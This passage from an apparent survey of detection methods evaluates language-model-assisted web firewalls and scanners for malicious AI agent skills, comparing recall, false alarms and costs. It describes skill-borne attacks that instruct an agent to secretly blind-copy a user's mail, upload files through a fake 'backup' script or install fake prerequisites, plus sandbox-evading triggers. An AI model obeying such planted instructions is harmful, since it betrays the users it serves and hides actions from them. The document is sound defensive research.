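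Between them, the four models missed eight different attacks. Sun and colleagues gave all eight back to every model with a new prompt that asked for the type of attack, its aim, any disguise and its severity. All four models now named the right type for six of the attacks, but labeled the other two, both file-path attacks, harmless. For four of the six, every model's explanation also scored at least 4 out of 5, and the researchers found no failure of understanding, even though at least one model had judged each of these four "not exploitable" in the detection test.

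Sun and colleagues conclude that understanding and detection are partly separate. They attribute only 12.5% to 50% of each model's misses to failures of understanding. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because each is a share of all eight attacks, including those the model caught. GLM's 50%, for example, means four of the eight attacks, although it missed only two.

The two prompts also contained different questions. A model can explain exactly what an injection is meant to do and still predict wrongly that the application would withstand it, so some of the gap may reflect missing information about the application. Another weakness is that DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the explanations, including its own. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna regrade the explanations from the main benchmark, all four models received lower marks and DeepSeek fell from second place to fourth.

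When a language model serves as a second check, asking it whether a request could exploit the application may lead it to guess about code it has not read. An operator could instead ask it what the request is meant to do and use a fixed policy to determine which aims to block, much like the phishing detector in which a simple classifier judged the signs that language models had found. On these requests, that might have caught six of the eight missed attacks. It would also flag more attempts that could not have succeeded, and nobody has tested how it would affect false alarms on ordinary requests.

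The models' severity ratings were also poor. They matched the experts' ratings for 35% to 55% of payloads, were too high for 41% to 60%, and were too low for 3% to 18%. An operator who blocked requests based on these ratings would therefore block too many.

### Noticing a disguise

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise obfuscation. Each model noticed it in 91 of 92 disguised attacks (98.9%) but fully identified the technique in only 49% to 59%. The models also reported a disguise in 59% to 64% of 100 plain attacks, so the 98.9% is weak evidence that they can tell disguised attacks from plain ones. Noticing a disguise would not be enough to classify a request as an attack, because ordinary requests also contain a lot of encoded text.

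The pattern was similar on 180 other records, many of them from the alerts of working firewalls. The models flagged 90% to 93% of disguises, fully identified 42% to 49%, and wrongly reported a disguise in 66% to 70% of plain attacks. Sun and colleagues did not repeat the detection test on these records, so the false-alarm rates in the table have not been confirmed on them.

The models could still identify the type of attack when payloads were disguised. They classified 97% to 98% of disguised payloads correctly, compared with 91% to 93% of plain ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that the encodings made the attacks easier to recognise. However, the two groups are not quite comparable, because the plain group also included 40 harmless requests, some of which the models mistook for attacks. Language models wrote the disguised versions, and the researchers classed only 80 of the 100 as functionally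 equivalent to the originals.

### What the grammar rules out

Simple rules compete with language models here partly because SQL has a formal grammar, an exact specification of which strings count as commands. A spammer can get past simple rules by restating an offer, but the attacker on the library's website cannot just type "please show me everyone's loans". The input has to escape from the place meant for a name and continue as valid SQL, or the database will reject it.

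This limits the disguises an attacker can use. The language's specification permits variations in letter case, spacing, comments and how numbers are written, so a defender can look them up and normalise them. A spelling corrector for email, by contrast, has to estimate what the writer meant.

The grammar still lets an attacker replace `'1'='1'` with `'2'='2'` or any of infinitely many other true conditions, and no program can decide in every case whether two pieces of code have the same effect. But the defender does not need to know whether the condition is true. Any comparison in a name field is suspicious enough, and a parser, which breaks code into its grammatical parts, can check for one.

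Regular expressions match fragments of the code, so they only approximate a parser. This probably explains part of CRS's heavy loss of recall to rewriting. With learned weights, the same 62 rules regained most of that recall without any model of what the code meant, which supports the grammar argument.

The argument is weaker where harmless visitors submit the same kinds of code as attackers. A programming forum has to accept SQL, and a support desk may accept HTML that also appears in script attacks. Cloudflare tells customers who use the strictest level of its version of CRS that they will probably have to disable some rules for applications with complex input. Grammar also cannot help when a request has an ordinary form. A thief's command to export data may be identical to one an administrator sends routinely.

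### Learned scores in commercial firewalls

Firewall companies have been adding trained models to their rules for years, though the best-documented examples are fast classifiers that score every request. Cloudflare's *Stop attacks before they are known* (2022) describes one trained on millions of attacks that the company's handwritten rules had caught. It was meant to recognise requests that resemble known attacks but match no rule. When a serious flaw in the Apache Commons Text software became public in October 2022, the model scored the attack as malicious, although the rules did not immediately block it. Cloudflare sells the product and chose this single success, and its announcement gives no recall or false-positive rate.

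The model runs in parallel with the rules, so it also scores requests that the rules let through. It is fast enough to do this, since Cloudflare's *Making WAF ML models go brrr* (2024) reports that its running time fell from 1,519 to 275 microseconds.

Cloudflare's advice to customers is more cautious than its announcement. Its attack score runs from 1 to 99, and low scores mean an attack is likely. Cloudflare's *WAF attack score* suggests blocking requests that score 20 or less, and advises against blocking everything below 50 because scores from 21 to 50 can include legitimate requests. Cloudflare updated the model in 2025 to reduce false positives (*Updated attack score model*, 2025). F5's *AI Powered Risk Scoring*, the guide to a competing product, also tells customers to watch for false positives in the more aggressive settings.

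Cloudflare still maintains its rules alongside the learned score and recommends using both. In March 2026 it had more than 700 of its own rules active, and its analysts typically released new ones every week.

Independent comparisons are scarce. open-appsec (2026) ranks its own machine-learning firewall first, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless requests passed) of 99.5%, against 94.1% for the best competitor. This is weak evidence because open-appsec designed the test and sells the firewall.

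Cloudflare has also tested its firewall with an adaptive attacker, a program it built to change each request according to what the firewall had blocked or passed. It ran the program on a test site across six categories of attack. Cloudflare reports that the program found gaps worth fixing and helped it explore variations that a fixed test might miss.

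## Scanners for AI agent skills, with and without a language model

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act on a computer, for example by reading files and running commands. An agent skill is an installable package of instructions for a particular job. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains the instructions in ordinary prose, often with example commands, and the package may also include scripts. Skills mix prose and code because each suits different parts of the job. For example, a script can convert a file the same way every time, while the prose covers when to convert it and what to do if the file is damaged.

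Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues found 98,380 skills in two public registries, neither of which vetted its listings (*Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026). A skill normally runs with all of its user's privileges, so it can open any file the user can.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill. At the start of a session, the agent reads only a short header with the skill's name and description. If a user's request matches the description, the agent loads the rest of SKILL.md and runs whatever code the instructions call for.

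Unlike the attacker on the library's website, who had to write valid SQL, an attacker who publishes a skill can use plain English, because the agent follows it. As with spam, the possible wordings are practically unlimited.

### One instruction, two meanings

Suppose a skill for processing invoices begins with "Before first use, download the converter from the address below and run it." This can be a normal setup step, but if an attacker controls the address, following the instruction installs malware. A rule-based scanner will flag both the legitimate and the malicious skill if it has a rule that matches the sentence, and neither if it doesn't. A semantic classifier can judge whether an invoice skill plausibly needs a converter, but a careful attacker will invent a need. Whether the skill is safe then depends on who controls the address, which the text doesn't show.

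Real attackers rely heavily on this trick. Of the 703 published malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, 607 included instructions for the agent or the user to install a fake prerequisite.

Other attacks need no malware. One email skill in the survey told the agent to blind-copy messages to an attacker and not to mention it to the user. Some companies archive their mail in a similar way, so the secrecy is the main warning sign. Another skill copied a legitimate one for presentation files and added three lines to the nearly 500 already there. The new lines told the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's file to a stranger's server.

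Liu and colleagues labeled 632 separate problems in the skills they confirmed as malicious. They found 84.2% of these in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in scripts. SKILL.md can contain commands as well as prose, so the 84.2% may include both. Techniques that manipulate the agent through its instructions made up 33.1% of the total. Still, a scanner that checked only the scripts would miss most of the problems.

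### How MalSkillBench verifies an attack

Guo and colleagues wanted evidence that each attack in their benchmark works. They planned attacks for 108 combinations of carrier (code, prose or both), harmful behaviour and position within the skill. They used a language model with its refusals disabled to write the attacks and disguise them as popular harmless skills.

A coding agent then ran each skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where monitoring software logged files opened, programs started and network connections made. An attack passed if the log or the agent's reply contained an expected sign, such as contact with a particular server, or if a second language model, GPT-5.4-mini, was at least 70% confident that the intended behaviour had occurred. The generator could rewrite a failed attack up to three times.

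Of the 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed, including 94.5% of those carried by code but only 75.8% of those carried by prose. The 703 published skills and 27 from existing scanners' test suites brought the total to 3,944. For a harmless comparison set, Guo and colleagues took 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace, and treated them as harmless because they had passed its security screening. Popular skills are a hard test because attackers often imitate them. A few of the 4,000 may be malicious, so some of the false alarms below may be correct detections.

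### What the language model added

Cisco, the network equipment company, and Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, offer skill scanners that work with or without a language model. Guo and colleagues tested each scanner both ways.

| Scanner | Recall | Harmless skills flagged (of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
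| Sentry, rules only | 28.7% | 548 (13.7%) |
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |

Adding a language model greatly increased recall in both scanners, but it also increased false alarms, which nearly quadrupled in Cisco's. With rules alone, Cisco's scanner was 3.7 times as likely to flag a malicious skill as a harmless one. The language model lowered that ratio to 2.5, so an alarm became less informative. In Sentry's scanner, the ratio doubled from 2.1 to 4.2, so an alarm became more informative. The scanners used different models (GPT-5.4-mini in Cisco's and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Sentry's) and probably different instructions, so the cause of the difference is unclear from this test.

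Guo and colleagues attribute the false alarms to harmless skills that install helpers, run commands or ask for access tokens, as the honest invoice skill would. They think the verdict should depend on whether the advertised task justifies such an action, which a rule that matches one line cannot determine.

The rules were weakest on attacks written in prose. The next table also includes AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner that relies on a language model.

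| Attack carried by | Cisco, rules only | Cisco, with language model | Sentry, with language model | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 46.9% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Prose | 18.7% | 83.1% | 97.6% | 74.8% |
| Both | 72.0% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Cisco's rules did best on attacks that used both instructions and a script, probably because these attacks have the agent download something for the script to use, and rules can detect a download. Sentry's rules caught 5.1% of attacks that consisted of one to three sentences in otherwise ordinary instructions.

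Scanners that use a language model also miss some types of attack. Cisco's scanner caught only 32.1% of the skills that instruct an agent to put false or biased material into its answers, and AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8%. Harmless skills also tell the agent what role to take and how to answer, so these attacks contain little that looks unusual. Sentry's scanner, the strongest detector, caught more than 91% of attacks for every type of behaviour. Its recall on attacks carried by prose was 97.6% in Guo and colleagues' results, although their abstract says the strongest detector "collapses" on such attacks.

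### Does the judge favour language models?

System logs confirmed most of the attacks that involve code. Attacks written in prose may leave no trace in those logs, so GPT-5.4-mini judged almost all of them. Cisco's scanner used the same model, so its score could be inflated if GPT-5.4-mini excluded attacks whose effects it failed to recognise.

The admission rules may also favour every scanner that uses a language model. Guo and colleagues counted an attack as verified even if the test agent noticed it and refused to comply, and they do not report how many attacks entered the benchmark this way. An attack that one language model easily spots is probably easier for others to spot too.

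The first bias cannot explain most of the gain. The judge rejected 414 prose candidates. Even if all of them were real attacks and Cisco's language model would have missed every one, its recall on prose would fall only from 83% to about 63%, still far above the 18.7% for rules. Sharing a model with the judge also gave no obvious advantage. AI-Infra-Guard also used GPT-5.4-mini and caught 74.8% of the prose attacks, while Sentry's scanner used another company's model and caught 97.6%. The judge also had a different task from the scanners, because it assessed what the agent wrote after loading the skill.

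The results on code are the best evidence that the gain is real, because the language model doubled the recall of Cisco's scanner there with little help from the judge. The 703 published skills, which two researchers confirmed by hand, also support this. Cisco's scanner caught 98.2% of them with the language model and less than 23% without it. However, only twelve of them targeted the agent's goals, role or rules, so they are weak evidence about attacks carried by prose. The 83.1% is probably somewhat too high, and nobody has measured by how much.

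Two reviewers also checked 300 of the generated attacks and agreed with the label each time. That makes wrongly admitted attacks unlikely, but the check could not reveal attacks that the judge wrongly rejected.

### Tools that check half a skill

Guo and colleagues tested pairs of older tools, one that detects malicious code packages and one that detects prompt injection, as an alternative to a specialised skill scanner. When a flag from either tool was enough, a typical high-recall pair caught 99.2% of the attacks but also flagged 96.4% of the harmless skills. When both tools had to flag a skill, some pairs produced no false alarms but caught at most 5% of the attacks.

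Adding one tool of each kind to Sentry's scanner did not help either. When any of the three could flag a skill, the best combination had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 88.5%, compared with 88.6% for Sentry's scanner alone. Running extra tools in parallel therefore gains little when those tools cannot compare a skill's text with what its code does.

### A test in which the language model did not help

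*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills and got a very different result. The rules alone caught 73 of the malicious skills (a recall of 0.91) and wrongly flagged 33 of the harmless ones. With a small language model, Qwen3:8B, the scanner caught 68 (0.85) and wrongly flagged 40.

The two tests gave different results for the rules alone, most likely because they counted different things as a flag. A third test, in *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), makes the pattern clearer. All three used Cisco's scanner without a language model.

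| Test | What counted as a flag | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | An alert of high or critical severity | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Not stated | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Any alert | 91% | 55% |

The skills also differed, and Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction text. Even so, a recall that ranges from 2.5% to 91% can hardly depend on the scanner alone. When any alert counted as a detection, the rules missed only seven malicious skills, so a language model could improve recall only slightly.

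When Truong-Le and colleagues added the language model, they also changed the decision rule to use the scanner's own verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". The scanner rated one malicious skill "safe" despite several medium-severity findings, any one of which would have been enough to flag it under the earlier rule. At least some of the lost recall therefore probably comes from the new rule.

The choice of model probably mattered too. Qwen3:8B has about eight billion parameters and runs locally, while Guo and colleagues used a commercial model. But model size does not fully explain the difference. Truong-Le and colleagues also had a system built around a 122-billion-parameter model judge the same skills from their content. It caught 68% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless ones.

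The data may explain part of the rest. Half of the malicious skills in the full collection came from MalSkillBench and half from Datadog, a monitoring company. Two thirds of the harmless ones came from a public list that nobody had checked for security, so some of the alarms counted as false could be correct. The test was also small. Adding the language model changed the totals by five malicious and seven harmless skills, which is weak evidence that it made the results worse.

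The two results can both be right, because a capable model can add a lot to rules that flag few skills, while a small model can add nothing to rules that already flag most of them. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require running both models on the same skills with the same decision rule.

### What running the skill adds

Truong-Le and colleagues also built a detector that runs each skill before judging it. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the agent, tries the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes with harmless dummy data. Its instructions are to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped and why. A program then looks for suspicious patterns in the agent's report and in the logs of files, processes and network traffic.

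Each pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity. The program multiplies this by a factor for the quality of the evidence, from 0.45 for a vague remark by the agent to 1.15 for an action that several logs confirm. If e₁ is the highest resulting score and e₂ to eₙ are the others, the total before final adjustments is

min(100, e₁ + 0.1 × (e₂ + … + eₙ) + B),

where B is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent evidence. The threshold for "malicious" is 35. A group of language models, led by the one with 122 billion parameters, receives this evidence along with the skill and gives the verdict. The researchers varied the evidence but kept the models the same.

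| Evidence | Recall | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill content only | 0.68 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Content and rule findings | 0.35 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Content and sandbox evidence | 0.79 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 0.85 | 5 | 0.89 |

Sandbox evidence was the only change in the test that both raised recall and reduced false alarms. Rule findings on their own halved recall. Perhaps a lack of serious findings made the models more likely to classify a skill as safe, though Truong-Le and colleagues did not test this. Combined with the sandbox evidence, the same findings helped catch five more malicious skills without new false alarms.

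Some of this improvement may come from having Opus, a second and probably stronger language model, read the skill, rather than from running it. If Opus finds a highly dangerous command in the skill's files and refuses to run it, the program multiplies 100 points by 0.85, and the resulting score of 85 is far above the threshold although nothing dangerous has happened. Testing a version in which Opus read each skill without running it would have separated the two effects.

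As the invoice example would lead one to expect, the detector also wrongly flagged a research skill that had the user download and run a vendor's installer and that sent an API key (a password for an online service) to the service it belonged to. The sandbox score was only 27.5, and the detector labeled the installation step benign in one of its own findings, but the final verdict was still "malicious", with a score of 92 out of 100.

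A sandbox can only observe behaviour that starts during the run. Liu and colleagues gave each run 60 seconds. They reviewed 413 suspicious skills that they had not confirmed as malicious and judged that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired, such as a date or the name of a company's live server. An attacker who expects a sandbox can add such a trigger on purpose. Truong-Le and colleagues did not test skills designed to evade their detector, and Guo and colleagues did not let attackers rewrite a skill after a scanner had caught it. All the recall figures for these scanners therefore come from fixed samples.

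### Skills from unfamiliar sources

A detector can also do well on a test by learning where the skills came from. Wang and colleagues combined 11 public collections and removed duplicates, which reduced the number of malicious MalSkillBench skills from 3,944 to 3,430. They also excluded 34 texts that were labeled malicious in one place and harmless in another. That left 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills.

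Three simple detectors that weigh words or short runs of characters had macro-F1 scores (the average of F1 for malicious skills and F1 for harmless ones) of 0.88 to 0.93 when training and test skills came from a random split of the whole collection. The scores fell to about 0.65 to 0.67 when the test skills came from three sources absent from the training data.

The best detector still caught 802 of 839 malicious skills from the new sources, but it also flagged 340 of 545 harmless ones (62%), compared with about 9% on the random split. Its F1 was 0.81 for malicious skills and 0.52 for harmless ones. It had apparently learned what harmless skills look like in particular collections, and it flagged skills written in unfamiliar styles. Training on a more balanced mix lowered the false-positive rate to 43%.

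Larger language models may generalise better, but Wang and colleagues did not test any. Their result is also a reason for caution about the F1 of 0.89 that Truong-Le and colleagues report in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. They developed their detector on skills from the same collections as the test skills, so nobody knows how well it would do on skills from other collections.

Rankings also depend on which attacks a test includes. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, caught 21.6% of the attacks in the full MalSkillBench and ranked ninth of twelve scanner configurations. It caught 87.9% of the 703 published skills, while AI-Infra-Guard caught 74.0%, down from 86.6% on the full benchmark. Most of the published skills delivered known malware, and two accounts had uploaded 81% of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of the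 33 that stole passwords or keys.

Cisco's scanner with its language model came first on the published skills, and the results by type of attack imply that Sentry's scanner caught at least 92%. These two also had the highest recall on the full benchmark. The order changed mainly among the other scanners, so Guo and colleagues overstate the change when they say that the two sets of attacks rank the scanners in almost opposite order. Still, a registry that judged scanners only by last year's attacks could choose one that does little against new ones.

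### How many alarms would be correct?

Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among the 98,380 in their survey, a base rate of 0.16%. They first narrowed the survey to 4,287 candidates by pattern matching, with a language model's help on the prose. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously in a sandbox, and two researchers reviewed those by hand. Among the confirmed malicious skills, 85 came from a single publisher and impersonated well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them.

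The next table applies the recall and false-positive rates from the two benchmarks to a registry of this size and base rate.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 157) | Harmless skills flagged (of 98,223) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 56 | 9,429 | 0.6% |
| Cisco, with language model | 146 | 35,974 | 0.4% |
| Sentry, rules only | 45 | 13,457 | 0.3% |
| Sentry, with language model | 154 | 23,009 | 0.7% |
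| Truong-Le and colleagues, all evidence | 133 | 8,185 | 1.6% |
| VirusTotal | 34 | 98 | 26% |

With Sentry's language model, a reviewer would open about 150 flagged skills for each real attack. The detector that runs each skill would reduce this to about 60, but that estimate is based on only 60 harmless skills, and the detector's true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 4% to 18%. VirusTotal's precision is far higher because it flagged only four harmless skills in the benchmark. If the attacks resembled the published ones, VirusTotal would catch about 138 of the 157 attacks, with a precision of 58%. It is therefore a sensible first check for known malware, though it would miss most attacks written in prose.

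The true base rate may be higher than 0.16%. If the sample of 413 is representative and every unfired trigger in it was malicious, about 4% of the survey's skills were malicious, and about 15% of the alarms from Sentry's language model would be correct. These estimates are probably too high, because Liu and colleagues report that 605 skills looked suspicious in the sandbox but were not confirmed as malicious by manual review, and that most of these were harmless tools.

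The false-positive rates are also uncertain because they come from popular skills, and an average registry entry may be easier or harder to classify. Guo and colleagues cite a count of more than 500 new skills a day on the major platforms. At that volume and the survey's base rate, Sentry's scanner would raise about 117 false alarms a day, and there would be less than one malicious skill a day on average.

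## Sending only flagged skills to a language model: SkillsMetric and SkillSieve

Cisco's scanner sends every skill to the language model. Most skills are harmless, so sending only those flagged by the rules can save a lot of money. However, attacks that the rules miss then never reach the model.

### SkillsMetric: five scores and a threshold

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents the first half of such a gate, a program that scores skills in five stages without a language model.

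| Stage | What raises the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern density | Dangerous commands and paths to stored passwords, relative to the length of the text | 0.15 |
| Statistical anomaly | A mix of characters unlike that of ordinary skills, as in encrypted data | 0.20 |
| Data flow | Code that reads sensitive data, transforms it and sends it out | 0.30 |
| Imports | Unusual combinations of code libraries | 0.15 |
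| Capability mismatch | Code that does things the description does not declare | 0.10 |

If s₁ to s₅ are the stage scores, each from 0 to 100, the total is

0.15·s₁ + 0.20·s₂ + 0.30·s₃ + 0.15·s₄ + 0.10·s₅ + bonus.

The bonus is 5 points when two stages respond and 10 when three or more do. The statistical stage does not count toward the bonus because it often responds to the same content as the pattern stage. The program flags a skill that scores at least 25. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold after scoring 138,133 public skills, of which 95% scored below 17 and 1.75% reached 25.

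Only the data-flow stage can flag a skill by itself, since it can contribute up to 30 points. A skill with the maximum pattern score of 15 and no other points passes.

The researchers tested the program on 2,000 harmless and 266 malicious skills. They made most of the malicious ones by inserting an attack into a real, harmless skill. The program caught 62% of the malicious skills and flagged about 5% of the harmless ones, by calculation from its published precision. Recall varied widely by type of attack:

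| Attack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Sending the user's data out | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Payload hidden in other data | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Plain dangerous command | 24 of 29 (83%) |
| Lasting backdoor | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Encoded payload | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Prompt injection | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Script from a remote address | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| Tampering with system settings | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Destruction of the user's files | 0 of 11 (0%) |

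With only 11 samples, the true rate for file destruction could be as high as 28%, but there is good reason to expect it to be low. Suppose a skill for freeing disk space deletes a folder. The command is the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of someone's photographs. It sends no data out, encodes nothing and needs no unusual library. The pattern stage could match the deletion command, but this would cause many false alarms because so many legitimate skills delete files.

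The prompt injections that the program caught happened to include code blocks, which raised the pattern score. Instructions written only in prose contained almost nothing for it to match. The 28% for remote scripts is also worrying, because these attacks resemble the fake prerequisites in most of the published malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected.

### What the fiftyfold saving leaves out

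Chen and colleagues propose using these scores to decide which skills a language model reviews. The system would pass skills that score below one threshold, automatically block those above a higher one (45, for example), and send the rest to the language model. They estimate that the model would review about 2% of skills, at about a fiftieth of the cost of reviewing them all. They did not test the combined system.

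The saving comes entirely from leaving 98% of skills unread. With a lower threshold of 25, even a perfect language model could raise the total caught to at most 166 of the 266 malicious skills, and it would never receive the 11 that destroy files. Semantic classification would be especially useful for those 11, because a reader can compare what a skill deletes with what it claims to do. The program gives them low scores because it finds no evidence either way, but the gate treats a low score as evidence of safety.

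Lowering the threshold to 10 would help with some of the missed attacks, but the language model would then have to read more than 17% of the public skills, which would reduce the saving to less than sixfold. The model would still not read a skill that scored zero.

Even the fiftyfold figure may be too high, because Chen and colleagues scored only the SKILL.md files of the public skills, without their scripts, to stay within download limits. In their test set, which included scripts for a fifth of the harmless skills, the program flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the saving would be about twentyfold.

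The proposed system would also automatically block many legitimate security tools, such as programs for testing a network's defences, without the review that might have cleared them. Roughly 400 of the public skills scored 45 or more. When the researchers inspected the highest-scoring ones by hand, most were tools of this kind.

Some evidence suggests that a language model would catch attacks the rules miss. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 run 150 malicious skills in a sandbox. Its output showed awareness of the threat for 53% of the remote-script attacks, while the rules caught 28%, but for only 32% of the plain dangerous commands, while the rules caught 83%. Using both could therefore catch more than either alone, provided the language model also reads the skills that the rules let through. This evidence is weak because words such as "malicious" or "credential" in the output counted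 as awareness. Claude also did not run any of the file-destruction skills.

### SkillSieve: rules, four questions and a jury

Hou and Yang built a complete gate in *SkillSieve* (April 2026, revised July 2026). Its first stage applies about 60 pattern rules and counts risky operations in the code. It also checks whether a skill's name imitates one of the 100 most popular skills, and measures surface features such as urgent wording and the number of web addresses. A weighted formula combines these results into a score from 0 to 1, and skills that score below 0.3 pass without further review.

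In the second stage, a language model, Kimi 2.5, answers four separate questions about each remaining skill:

- Do the instructions match the stated purpose? (weight 0.35)
- Does the skill need the permissions it asks for? (0.25)
- Does it conceal anything or bypass safety checks? (0.25)
- Do the scripts and commands agree with the description? (0.15)

Each answer is a risk score from 0 to 1, and a skill moves on to the next stage if the weighted total is at least 0.4. No single answer can bring the total to 0.4. If a skill's instructions flatly contradict its purpose but the other three answers are zero, the total is only 0.35, so the skill passes without reaching the next stage.

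In the third stage, a jury of three models from different companies (GLM-5.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1) votes on whether a skill is malicious. If they disagree, each model receives the others' evidence and votes again. Two "malicious" votes are then enough to classify the skill as malicious. If two models vote "safe" and one votes "malicious", the system treats the skill as malicious until a person has reviewed it.

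Hou and Yang tested the system on 390 skills that people had labeled.

| After stage | Malicious flagged (of 55) | Harmless flagged (of 335) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules | 55 (recall 1.000) | 106 (31.6%) | 34% |
| 2. Four questions | 55 (1.000) | 28 (8.4%) | 66% |
| 3. Jury | 52 (0.945) | 5 (1.5%) | 91% |

The later stages removed 101 of the 106 false alarms but also cleared three malicious skills. The system holds a skill on any split vote, so all three jurors must have classified those skills as safe. Agreement among models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe.

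The jury agreed without debate on 76 of the 83 skills it received. Of the seven it debated, four ended with two votes for "safe" and one for "malicious". One of these four was malicious, so a simple majority vote would have missed it. The other three were safe, and make up three of the five remaining false alarms.

Precision would be lower in a real registry, where a much smaller share of skills is malicious than the benchmark's 14%. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, examined 66,157 skills on ClawHub and confirmed 627 (0.95%) as malicious. At that rate, given SkillSieve's recall and false-positive rate, about 38% of its alarms would be correct. At the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found, about 9% would be. Precision might be somewhat better than these estimates, because the harmless skills in the benchmark may be unusually difficult to classify. The rules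 flagged 32% of them but only 14% of a full copy of ClawHub.

### Thirteen false alarms out of fourteen

The most favorable evidence for this arrangement comes from software the rules were not written for. Hou and Yang added 13 patterns for JavaScript and TypeScript to SkillSieve, then ran it on 52 packages for Feishu, ByteDance's workplace platform, called Lark outside China. The rules flagged 14 packages, and the language model cleared 13 of them.

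Many of the false alarms came from harmless text. Timestamps in documentation matched a rule for delayed attacks, and long web addresses matched a rule for encoded text. One mail package's explanation of its defenses against prompt injection quoted a typical attack phrase, which matched the rule for such attacks. A reader who understands the surrounding text can easily dismiss all of these.

The package that remained flagged stored a secret key in a plain text file at a predictable location, which is a weakness but does not make the package malicious. Because none of the 52 packages contained a confirmed attack, the test shows only that review can remove false alarms. The language model did not review the 38 packages that the rules had not flagged, so any attack in them would have gone unnoticed.

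### When does the gate save money?

Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the cost per skill of each stage, p₂ the share of skills that reach the second stage, and p₃ the share of those that reach the third. The average cost per skill is

c₁ + p₂ · (c₂ + p₃·c₃).

The rules run on a $440 computer without a graphics processor and cost almost nothing. They flagged 6,871 of the 49,592 skills in the ClawHub copy, or about 14%. Hou and Yang estimate that the two later stages together cost about $0.04 for each flagged skill. The average across all skills is therefore 0.14 × $0.04 = $0.0056 per skill, which they round to $0.006. At that rate, checking the whole registry would cost $297, compared with an estimated $496 for one language model to read every skill at $0.01 each.

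The language models read only a seventh of the skills, but the saving is smaller than that fraction suggests because SkillSieve's review costs four times as much per skill as a single reading by one model. If the rules flagged more than 25% of skills, having one model read everything would be cheaper. They flagged 27% of the Feishu packages, so filtering those with rules first would have cost slightly more.

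The $0.01 is also only one possible price. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text six skill scanners processed and priced it at public rates. Skill-vetter, a set of instructions that guides a coding agent through an audit, had the best F1 of the six. With the small open model Qwen3.6, it caught 93% of malicious skills, flagged 6.3% of harmless ones, and cost about $0.0012 a skill. At that price, reading all 49,592 skills would cost about $58, a fifth of the estimate for SkillSieve. The same scanner did worse with GPT-5.4, flagging 31% of harmless skills, and would cost about $25,000 for the full set.

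SkillSieve's main financial advantage may therefore be its low false-positive rate. In this registry, a rate of 6.3% would produce about 3,100 false alarms, while 1.5% would produce about 740. If each false alarm took even a dollar of someone's time, that difference would outweigh the $240 saved on model fees. However, the two systems were tested on different sets of skills, so these rates are not directly comparable.

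### What the rules never pass on

*SkillSieve* does not test the language models on all 390 skills, so the effect of its gate on recall is hard to isolate. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for a similar system, using 150 malicious and 1,500 harmless skills. The system selects skills for review with 530 patterns, and GPT-5.4-mini then reads only the passages around each match.

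| Arrangement | Recall | False-positive rate | Skills read by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 90.0% | 27.1% | 0 |
| Rules, then model | 76.9% | 1.1% | 540 |
| Model reads everything | 80.4% | 1.8% | 1,650 |

The gate cut the number of model calls by two thirds but lowered recall by 3.5 percentage points. That is a reasonable trade, although the loss is larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.0 points with the gate and 1.0 without it. Some of the loss may come from giving the model excerpts instead of whole files. The rules missed 15 malicious skills, which were therefore never sent to the model, but the model wrongly cleared more than 15 of the malicious skills it did receive.

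These skills were a fixed sample, though, and Yang, Fu and colleagues exclude attackers who have studied the rules. Rules can also miss far more than 10% of attacks when the skills come from other sources. On sources that Wang and colleagues had kept out of their training data, the rule-based scanner SkillFortify caught 25% of malicious skills and flagged half of the harmless ones. The rules in NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner caught none of the malicious skills.

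Yang, Ying and colleagues also show that a scanner can catch many more malicious skills when a language model reads every skill. One of their collections has 93 malicious skills whose attacks are mostly in plain language. The rules in Cisco's scanner caught seven of them. With Qwen3.6 reading every skill, the scanner caught 90. If the same rules and severity threshold had decided which skills to send to the model, it would have received only those seven of the 93.

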